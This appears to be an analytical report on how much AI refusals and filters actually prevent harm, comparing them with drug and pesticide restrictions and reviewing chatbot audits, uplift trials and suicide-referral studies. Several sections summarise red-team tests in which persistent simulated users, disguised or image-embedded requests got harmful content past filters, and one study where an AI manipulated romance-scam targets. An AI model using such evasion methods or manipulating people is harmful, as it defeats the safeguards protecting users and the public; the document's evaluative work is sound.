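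Ireland withdrew the same drug all at once in January 2006. According to *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*, the rate of hospital visits for overdoses involving it was 84% lower over the next three years than over the previous three. Sales of other prescription compound painkillers rose 48% between 2005 and 2006, but overdoses with other painkillers rose far less than overdoses with the withdrawn drug fell. In both countries, patients who needed pain relief accounted for most of the switching, which did little harm because the replacements were less deadly.

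### Twenty reviews of means restriction

These two cases could be unusually favourable. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, December 2025) combines 20 systematic reviews covering 179 separate studies in 32 countries. Overall, the findings support means restriction, but the quality of the reviews is poor. On a standard checklist, 12 of the 20 received the bottom grade, "critically low", which means two or more serious weaknesses. Only three rated high, and one of those, on suicide on roads, found no studies to include.

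The reviews usually received low grades because they lacked a protocol registered in advance and a list of reasons for excluding each rejected study. Several of them predate the register that made such protocols routine. A review with both faults can still be right, though readers have less protection against selective reporting. The more basic problem is that nearly all the underlying studies are observational, because governments don't assign bridge safety measures or bans at random.

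Barriers at places where people jump have the largest effects. The best-rated review pooled 12 studies and found that deaths at the protected sites fell by 91%. But the ten reviews of barriers largely cover the same few sites, so together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent reviews would be.

Two reviews give almost the same estimate of how much jumping suicides rise at sites near protected ones, but with different precision. A 2013 meta-analysis found a 44% increase at nearby sites and an 86% reduction at the protected ones. A later review by NICE, Britain's health guidance body, estimated a 46% increase elsewhere, which was not significant because the interval ran from a 16% fall to a rise of more than 150%. This does not show that nobody went to another site instead. Steeg and colleagues judged that the fall at the protected sites more than made up for the rise nearby, though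 the percentages alone cannot establish this because they start from different numbers of deaths.

The best evidence of a fall in total suicides comes from bans on the most hazardous pesticides. In the higher-quality studies, pesticide suicides fell by 28–61% and all suicides by 7–45%. Because pesticides caused a large share of suicides in several of these countries, a benefit could be detected in the national total, unlike with co-proxamol. In Sri Lanka, for example, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, after a round of bans, and total suicides fell from 18.3 to 14.3. The total fell almost as much as pesticide suicides did (4.0 compared with 4.3), which would make d less than 0.1 if nothing else changed.

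The Sri Lankan figures come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies in 26 countries. It found no general pattern of an equivalent shift to other methods, but household gas complicates that finding. From the 1950s onwards, many countries replaced a poisonous gas supply with a safer one, and suicides by gas fell sharply. Suicides by other methods then rose in 8 of the 13 places where Lim and colleagues could calculate the change.

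Displacement may explain some of that, but not all of it. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. That increase is more than twice the number of deaths prevented, so people switching from gas to other methods can hardly account for all of it. Suicide was probably rising there for other reasons. In England and Wales, total suicides fell by a third as gas suicides disappeared. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of safer gas from the background trend.

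Results for firearms laws were weaker. Steeg and colleagues reported small effects and serious methodological problems. In studies of young people, gun suicides usually fell after restrictions but total suicides did not, perhaps because few suicides in that age group involved guns.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone, designed to release its dose slowly. People who misused it crushed the tablet to defeat the slow release. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old tablet and sold only a version hard to crush or dissolve. This too was a passive measure, and patients who took the drug as prescribed got the same pain relief.

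The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin to deter abuse succeeded by the narrow measure of reported OxyContin misuse, which fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. But heroin deaths, which had been fairly stable for a decade, more than tripled over the same four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

An interrupted time series could not settle whether one caused the other, because too much else happened around 2010. States were adopting databases to track prescriptions, and Florida was closing down clinics that sold opioids freely. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead. The new tablet arrived everywhere at once, but it should have mattered most where many people had been misusing the old one. If it pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in those states. In a later paper, two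 of the three researchers wrote the comparison as:

Deaths in state s, year t = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × OxyContin misuseₛ + θₜ × painkiller misuseₛ + error

The term αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, and γₜ accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Both misuse rates date from before the change. The main coefficient, δₜ, measures how much more deaths had risen by year t in a state with one percentage point more OxyContin misuse. With the last term included, the comparison is between states with similar misuse of painkillers in general, which helps to rule out policies aimed at all opioids as an explanation.

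Before 2010, heroin deaths were unrelated to OxyContin misuse across states, with a correlation of 0.019. From 2011, they rose faster in states with high misuse, and the gap kept growing. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. States typically differed by only about a quarter of a point, which corresponds to about 0.6 deaths per 100,000. Alpert and colleagues estimated that the new tablet could explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

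The result held when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida and when they controlled for state drug laws. Heroin prices did not fall faster in the exposed states, and cocaine deaths showed no similar break at that stage. Critics have pointed out that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accepted a slight rise from 2007, but that rise doesn't explain why the trend broke so sharply in 2010, or why it broke most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

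The evidence for a benefit was much weaker. Deaths from the class of opioids that includes oxycodone seemed to fall in some versions of the analysis, but deaths from all prescription and synthetic opioids combined did not clearly fall. For overdoses of all kinds, the estimates suggested an increase but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the change had moved deaths from one drug to another without reducing the total, but their data show only that any net benefit was too small or too uncertain to detect.

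A second team, Evans, Lieber and Power, ranked states by oxycodone supply instead of by surveys of misuse. Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) reported their conclusion that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", which means d was about 1.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found that heroin deaths kept rising faster in the exposed states until 2016. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, also rose faster there from 2013, followed by cocaine deaths, mostly those that also involved synthetic opioids. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2017. These results are the reverse of the slower benefit that supporters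 of the new tablet could still have hoped for, in which existing users might switch to heroin but fewer people would start misusing OxyContin and deaths would eventually fall.

They also counted people entering opioid treatment for the first time, a rough measure of new addiction, and found that this number rose faster in the exposed states too. Powell and Pacula argue that the new tablet sent many customers to illegal dealers. As the market grew, in their account, suppliers turned to cheap, potent fentanyl, and the danger spread to people who may never have used OxyContin.

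Powell and Pacula's national estimate, that the new OxyContin tablet had more than doubled the country's overdose rate by 2017, needs more caution. To calculate it, they had to predict overdoses in a country with no OxyContin misuse, although no state was in that position. Their model has overdoses in such a country declining after 2010, which they conceded might come from extrapolating too far. The pattern across states is stronger evidence than the national total, but it has other possible explanations. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a 2024 study of West Virginia, identifies the general decline in opioid supply as a possible cause alongside the new tablet.

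The tablet's potential benefit may also have been small. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, a 2025 article on Canada's debate over requiring such tablets, notes that most opioid deaths there did not involve crushing or injecting pills meant to be swallowed. Even a tablet that completely prevented this form of misuse could not prevent deaths from other forms.

### Burglars and search engines

Criminologists have argued for decades about displacement, where crime prevented in one place moves elsewhere, as when a burglar stopped by a new lock tries the house next door. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", where crime also fell in places or at times the measure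 didn't cover. One likely reason is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. When crime did move and the study allowed a full tally, the measure usually prevented more crime than it displaced. A 2019 review of policing at crime hot spots, by Anthony Braga and colleagues, also found that diffusion of benefits to surrounding areas was more likely than displacement.

These reviews are evidence against the assumption that determined people always find another way. But evaluators mostly looked for displaced crime in neighbouring streets, so they would have counted a burglar who switched from houses to online fraud as a success.

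Search engines are closer to AI assistants because they also answer almost any query from almost anyone by default. In 2013 Google and Microsoft began blocking results for searches associated with child abuse material and showing warnings. Chad Steel, who studies online child exploitation, reported in 2015 that such searches had fallen by 67% in a year. The Russian search engine Yandex had not introduced similar blocking and saw no comparable fall. This makes it more likely that the blocking caused the drop, though Yandex's users differ from Google's in many other ways.

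A fall in searches does not necessarily mean a fall in harm. Some people may have stopped, while others may have moved to file-sharing networks or hidden websites that leave no trace in search data. The study is good evidence that a universal default can change what people do on the service, which is the term c in the equation for net harm, but it gives little information about d.

### What decides whether harm comes back

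The displacement ratio can be split into two parts:

d = s × r

Here s is the share of blocked people who switch to something else, and r is how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. Separating the two helps explain how the OxyContin reformulation could fail so badly without most users moving to heroin. In one survey of 153 OxyContin users, cited by Alpert and colleagues, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, or only about 23% of the sample. But if heroin were, say, four times as deadly, those switchers alone would make d about 0.9. Co-proxamol had plenty of substitution but few extra deaths because r was low. Estimating displacement from a cautious AI assistant would therefore require knowing both how many people leave for another tool and how much more dangerous that tool is. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates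 to examine.

How long the demand lasts has a large effect on s. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) studied 127 people who came to an Oxford hospital after paracetamol overdoses. 77% had used only tablets already at home. Those who had bought tablets for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent and more often needed an antidote. The sample was mostly young women and included only people who reached hospital, so it can't represent everyone at risk. Still, it suggests that a default works best on the larger, more impulsive group and less well on the people in greatest danger. Addiction differs because the craving returns every day, which gives the person many chances to find another supplier.

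*A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study from 2026, found high rates of repeat poisoning. It supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but concludes that they are unlikely to prevent repeat poisoning. Preventing repetition calls for care after the first episode.

Substitutes can also change in response to the measure. No business lost customers when people stopped dying from household gas, so none had a reason to invent a replacement. People who misused OxyContin were regular buyers, and their move to illegal dealers made it profitable to supply something cheaper and stronger. Study length therefore matters, because an evaluation that stopped in 2013 would have put d near 1, while one that continued to 2017 would have put it well above 1. Misuse of AI for profit, such as fraud, seems more likely to create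 this kind of market than a question someone asks once in a moment of distress.

Finally, a measure that fails with existing users can still be worthwhile if it keeps new people from starting. This was the best hope for the new OxyContin tablet, but there was no sign of this effect in the treatment data. A refusal by a mainstream assistant might work better on someone who casually asks for a fake nude picture and has never heard of undressing sites. But if the refusal prompts him to search for one, he may find a tool that also fulfills any other request he makes.

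## How much refusals and filters prevent within a conversation

In the equation for net harm, c is the share of harm through an assistant that a safeguard prevents there. Nobody seems to have measured c directly for deliberate misuse, where the user knows the request is harmful. The closest evidence comes from tests of real products in mid-2026, in which the strongest chatbots withstood more than nine in ten persistent attempts to get harmful content and the weakest withstood only about a third. These are shares of attempts rather than of harm, so how far they differ from c depends on how bad the failures were and whether the answers would have helped anyone do damage.

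### The layers a request passes through

When someone asks a chatbot for help planning an attack, a commercial product can intervene at up to four points. A filter on the input may block the request before it reaches the model. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A filter on the output may withhold the answer or cut it off partway through. Later, the company may review the account and ban the user or call the police.

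Refusals are trained into the model, but the company chooses whether to add other protections. *Online Harms AI Audit*, a McGill University study (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), explains that a company can offer the same model in two forms. The public uses an app with the full set of protections, while outside developers connect their own software to the model through an API, often with few or no filters. A companion app built on the API has the model's trained refusals but may have no other protections.

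Adding layers of safeguards helps less when they miss the same harmful requests, and wording that hides a request's purpose from a filter often hides it from the model too. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one in 1,000 would get past all three. That would rise to one in ten, or 100 times as many, if all three missed exactly the same requests.

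Unlike the other layers, account reviews can take in a pattern across many conversations, but a banned user can come back. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Steel and colleagues report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" planning. The user then opened a second account, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI has since lowered the threshold. The ban probably prevented very little, and a report to the police might have done more, though that can't be known.

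Other companies do make such reports. Meta told reporters that it had contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Police would have to follow up on these warnings to learn how many concerned a real plan.

### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it outright. That decision depended on how the request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the prompt was worded like an engineering problem and refused when it sounded a little more suspicious, so a user with bad intentions could get the details by choosing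 the first wording.

The replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the request. During training, one grading model scores each answer for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product:

reward = h × s

To illustrate with invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and points to a legitimate source might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Over many rounds of training, the model becomes more likely to give the third kind of answer. OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when a user clearly states an intention to hurt someone,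 even if the information is general.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. In the better controlled of their two comparisons, they trained two versions of a small model that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version gave safe answers more often when the user's purpose was unclear, and the two versions did about equally well on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts. The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher for prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher for malicious ones. However, it was also newer and more capable in other ways, so the difference can't all be attributed to the new training.

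AI graders produced those results by applying OpenAI's own content policy, which the company had just loosened to allow broad overviews of some criminal methods. A separate test is a better check because outside reviewers rated answers without seeing the policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's, and 90% of GPT-5's, compared with 85% of o3's. These gains are modest, but reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe in the first comparison and half as many in the second.

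The change in severity may matter more for c than the change in frequency. Two models could give unsafe answers equally often, with one giving vague overviews and the other working recipes. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

In the cleaner comparison, the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher than the refusal-trained version on a four-point helpfulness scale for malicious prompts. Part of this gain arises because a flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition. But the human reviewers also found the safe-completion version more helpful, preferring it in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained version in 30%.

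### When a block prevents nothing

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have given a harmful answer and the user would have acted on it. The first condition often fails because the model would have refused even without the filter.

In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how to divide the credit. When a filter blocks a request, it sends back a fixed message and the model never receives the request. Anyone with the stored responses can therefore count the filter's blocks and the model's own refusals separately. The filter's share is its blocks divided by all the refusals. Zhang and colleagues put one filter, which reads only text, in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test. They changed only what the filter could read:

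| What the filter could read | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which was inside an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A filter in a real product could face either of the first two situations but not the third, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. Researchers can create the third situation by accident, since their test software often stores the plain request and passes it to the defence. Zhang and colleagues found that four other published test programs allowed this mistake. A different defence appeared to reduce successful attacks by as much as 63 points. That reduction shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant, when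 the defence received only what an attacker would send.

The middle row allows a rough estimate of how many blocks were redundant. In one of those tests, the filter blocked 28 requests and passed 72 to the model, which refused 34 of them (47%). If the model would also have refused 47% of the blocked requests, then about 13 of the 28 blocks were redundant and the filter added only 15 refusals. The true number is probably lower, because a filter tends to catch the most obviously harmful requests, which the model is also likely to refuse.

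Zhang and colleagues also ran some models without a filter, which shows how many harmful answers the filters prevented. One filter blocked all 100 undisguised requests meant for Qwen3-VL, but it prevented at most three harmful answers, because the model had answered only three of those requests harmfully without it. Another model, Pixtral, gave harmful answers much more often, including to 60% of requests presented as images. A filter able to read images cut this to 2%, preventing 58 harmful answers per 100 requests, while two text-only filters in the same position made no real difference.

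Which part of a product refuses a request doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the whole product is safe. It matters a lot to a company deciding whether to keep a filter, since a redundant filter can still block legitimate users. The company might reasonably keep it in case someone finds a way past the model's training. But counting every layer's blocks as harm prevented would include requests that the model would have refused anyway.

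### Audits of deployed chatbots

In May and June 2026, Steel and colleagues tested complete chatbot products by having an AI model play a determined user who pressed for harmful content for up to 20 turns. The requests covered six of the harm categories in Bill C-34, Canada's proposed online safety law, including incitement to violence, help with terrorism, bullying of children and fake intimate images. Another AI model judged the answers, and an attempt succeeded only if the chatbot fully complied and gave a convincing, specific answer. Of 420 attempts, 145 (35%) succeeded.

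That average hides large differences between companies. Each figure below is the share of about 60 attempts that succeeded:

| Product | Through the API | Through the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Claude and Meta AI reached similar results by different means. Claude's protection came mainly from the model's own refusals, and its API, which has fewer protections, did at least as well as its app. Meta AI relied on a filter that blocked 87% of conversations. Most blocks came at the opening of the conversation, before the simulated user had asked for anything dangerous. This stops attackers, but presumably some ordinary users too. ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but Steel and colleagues could not tell whether extra filters explained this, because the app mostly ran a different model.

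Steel and colleagues repeated each test up to three times. In 27% of cases, and 50% for Gemini, the same goal succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. A refusal therefore gives limited assurance that someone who starts again will also fail.

A new version of a model can also shift risk from one kind of harm to another. When Google released a new Gemini model during the study, the overall success rate of attempts through the API rose only from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts involving self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while those involving the bullying of children rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. The samples are small, but the shifts are large enough to take seriously, and a company that tracked only the overall rate would have missed them.

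The Canadian audit simulated users who knew how to wear down a chatbot. In December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a simpler test in which they posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They put 18 scenarios about violent attacks to ten chatbots and collected 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The supposed teenagers showed signs of distress or extremist views before asking about targets and weapons.

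On average the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity helped in every test, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google said the test had used an older model.

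Meta AI was therefore one of the worst products in the first test and one of the best in the second, about six months later. Meta said it had fixed the problem after the first test, which may partly explain the improvement. The tests also defined failure differently. CCDH and CNN counted a failure when a chatbot gave a troubled teenager the location of a school or advice on buying a gun. That information is easy to find, and the chatbot's mistake was to ignore what the user had just said. The Canadian audit counted a failure only when a chatbot fully complied with a plainly harmful goal. A filter tuned to dangerous words would do well on the Canadian audit but could still miss most of the failures that CCDH and CNN counted.

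CCDH has also repeatedly tested ChatGPT using accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, with questions about self-harm, drugs and similar subjects. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) reports that CCDH rated 43% of responses harmful in 2025 and 53% when it repeated the questions after the launch of GPT-5. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a further report in November 2026 that put the figure at 41%, or 82% with simple workarounds. CCDH campaigns for regulation and chose the questions itself, so these are not rates for ordinary teenage users. The increase from 41% to 82% is more informative because it compares the same product with and without the workarounds.

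These tests allow a rough estimate of c for determined users. Subtracting the success rates in the Canadian audit from 1 gives about 0.95 for Claude and Meta AI, between 0.4 and 0.6 for ChatGPT, and about 0.35 for Gemini. This assumes that a chatbot without safeguards would have complied every time and that every failure does equal harm.

The second assumption is clearly wrong. All four successful attempts against Claude's app asked only for help finding a tool to make fake intimate images. Steel and colleagues considered this help less directly usable than some of the self-harm content that other products gave. If the worst content is also the hardest to get, c is higher than these figures indicate. Repeated attempts, however, lower c.

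People who make one casual attempt should be easier to stop than the Canadian audit's simulated attacker. But c may not be close to 1 even for them, because most chatbots in the CCDH and CNN tests failed without any clever wording from the user. They failed when a dangerous request looked like an ordinary factual question. The user could usually have found the answer on a map or a shop's website, so a refusal would have prevented little unless the conversation itself changed the user's mind.

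### Whether the blocked help would have mattered

*Uplift* is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with the other resources available. Researchers measure it by giving one group an AI model and the web, giving another group only the web, and comparing the results.

Uplift limits what a refusal can achieve. Let U be the harm that someone would do with the assistant divided by the harm they would do with the web alone. If everyone refused simply carries on with the web, the displacement ratio is d = 1/U, and the share of blocked harm that stays prevented is:

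1 − d = 1 − 1/U

If U is 1, the assistant adds no harm, so refusing prevents none, however reliably it refuses. If U is 2, a refusal prevents half the harm, and if U is 5, it prevents four-fifths.

Biology has the most trials. Anthropic reported one in its safety report for two models, the *Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* system card (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the models they used had their safeguards removed. Experts' scores averaged 25% for the group with only the web, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with the stronger Opus 4, though the groups were very small (eight to ten people each). Scores are surely not proportional to harm, since a plan that scores 63% may fail as completely as one that scores 25%. If they were proportional, Opus 4's U would be about 2.5 and a perfect refusal would prevent 60%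 of the harm.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a larger effect. People without biology training worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, those with AI models outscored experts who had only the web. The safeguards were on in this trial, but 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed. That suggests a low c for this kind of question in the models tested, though people solving assigned problems may not word their requests as an attacker would.

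Both of those trials took place at a desk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning them to work with AI models or with only the web. Together, their tasks imitated the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with about five in the web group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated U of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible both with no uplift and with a refusal preventing more than half the harm.

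Fraud requires no laboratory skills, so good writing and patience contribute more to its success. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI model and the other a human. When the partners made a request, 46% of participants complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's. The study compared the AI with a human operator instead of with the web, so it doesn't give a value for U as used above, but it does suggest that criminals could replace paid staff with AI and get better results. The study also ran popular safety filters on scam conversations of this kind, and the filters detected none of the scams. Each message in a romance scam can be friendly, so a filter that checks messages for dangerous content has little to detect. For this kind of fraud, c could be close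 to zero while the uplift is considerable.

Sceptics of refusals can point to the laboratory trial. If novices fail mostly because of poor laboratory technique, then blocking an explanation prevents little harm, and the burden on students and researchers matters more. The same reasoning applies to the addresses and shopping advice in the CCDH and CNN tests.

Defenders reply that uplift depends on the model and has been rising. In Anthropic's trial, the stronger of two models released on the same day gave much more help than the other. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. If uplift keeps rising, the same refusal becomes more valuable with each generation, even if c stays the same.

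The defenders have the better argument for the most capable models, at least in biology, because a null result from weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones. But refusals don't necessarily become more valuable at the same rate for every assistant. All three biology trials compared AI with the ordinary web, but U falls back towards 1 for anyone who can switch to an equally good assistant.

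## Default responses to suicidal users and protections for minors

A user who is thinking about suicide is the person at risk, and needs help as well as protection from dangerous information. Leaving with nothing useful can therefore be a bad outcome for this user, even though it counts as a success in a test of deliberate misuse.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). It also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Australian Psychological Society). These numbers have probably grown since, because ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million to more than 900 million by February 2026 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related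 work*, 2026).

### From a disclosure to help

Companies intend the default response to work in five steps. The assistant recognises that the user is in distress, withholds details that would make an attempt more dangerous, and refers the user to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust. The user then contacts that service or person, which makes the user safer.

Withholding details can protect someone who never contacts anyone. A referral helps only if all the other steps succeed, so its benefit is a product:

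Harm prevented by referral = H × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

The benefit of default referrals is H × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. H is the harm that would otherwise come to users at risk, p₁ is the share of cases in which the assistant recognises the distress, p₂ is the share of recognised cases in which it makes a referral, p₃ is the share of referrals that lead to contact, and p₄ is the share of harm that the contact prevents. Raising p₂ from 90% to 99% increases the benefit by a tenth, while raising p₃ from 1% to 2% doubles it.

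OpenAI has published the most about recognising risk. It updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. A later update addressed warning signs that build up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used simulated conversations that the company designed to be difficult.

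The argument for withholding details about suicide methods resembles the argument for means restriction, because a suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another way. But information is easier to replace than a withdrawn drug, and no published study seems to have measured how many attempts these refusals prevent.

Far fewer people contact a crisis service than see its number. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, ran an advertisement for the US national suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times to people searching for suicide-related terms. They clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, equal to about 15% of clicks but only 0.61% of showings.

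The 0.61% is a share of showings, so a person who searched five times and called once would count as one call in five showings. It also leaves out anyone who called from Google's own hotline banner, which probably appeared above the advertisement in many searches. Onie and colleagues cite reports that these banners increased calls by 10% in some cases. But the 2019 campaign had no comparison group, and some callers might have found the number without the advertisement.

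If each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users saw one referral a week and called at the same rate, they would make about 7,300 calls a week. That is a lot of calls from a default that burdens other users very little, even though more than 99% of the people who saw the referral would not call.

Those at greatest risk may be the hardest to reach. In a second campaign, in Australia, people who searched for help clicked on the advertisement 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, which clinicians call help negation. However, people in the higher-risk group who clicked were at least as likely as the others to use the site's resources.

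There is even less evidence on the last step, because no study appears to have followed users from a chatbot's referral to a later outcome. Research on other programmes gives some reason for caution, because those that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but not, on average, behaviour, according to a summary in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026).

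### What chatbots do when the user declines help

Since most people do not call, how a chatbot responds when a user refuses may matter more than its first referral. Nepal and colleagues tested these responses in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. The statements were split equally among passive wishes to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and intentions to act.

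Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, for example by saying they preferred to keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until the chatbot replied without a referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

The chatbots did almost equally well at the start. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Nearly all of these first referrals named a specific service, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

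The chatbots then differed widely in persistence, which Nepal and colleagues measured as the number of user refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, 0.01, and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest, 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal at least half the time, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

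The results for five of the chatbots show why persistence is a poor measure of quality on its own. The two middle columns cover replies during the period when the user was declining help:

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten refusals | Replies asking about safety | Replies asking about barriers to help | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
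| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 97% | 2% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 99% | 0% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, but almost never repeated the referral straight away. It brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations after the subject had changed, which its persistence score of 0.01 doesn't reflect. The script moved on as soon as a reply contained no referral, so the score can't distinguish a chatbot that stopped giving referrals altogether from one that paused them to let the user talk.

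The chatbots rarely asked why the user was declining help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping the user from getting it. Gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople how to help prevent suicide, treats this question as an important part of persuading someone to accept help. A person may refuse to call because an earlier call went badly or because someone at home would overhear, and these problems need different solutions.

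Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). Gatekeeper training aims instead to connect the person with someone else. This pattern could be a particular problem for a user who already says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to.

The companies' models also differed in how often they advised users to move away from anything dangerous. When the user was declining help, OpenAI's models gave this advice in 65–97% of replies, Anthropic's in 2–29% and Google's in 4–6%. Given the evidence for means restriction, this advice could matter more than another mention of a hotline, though the audit could not test that.

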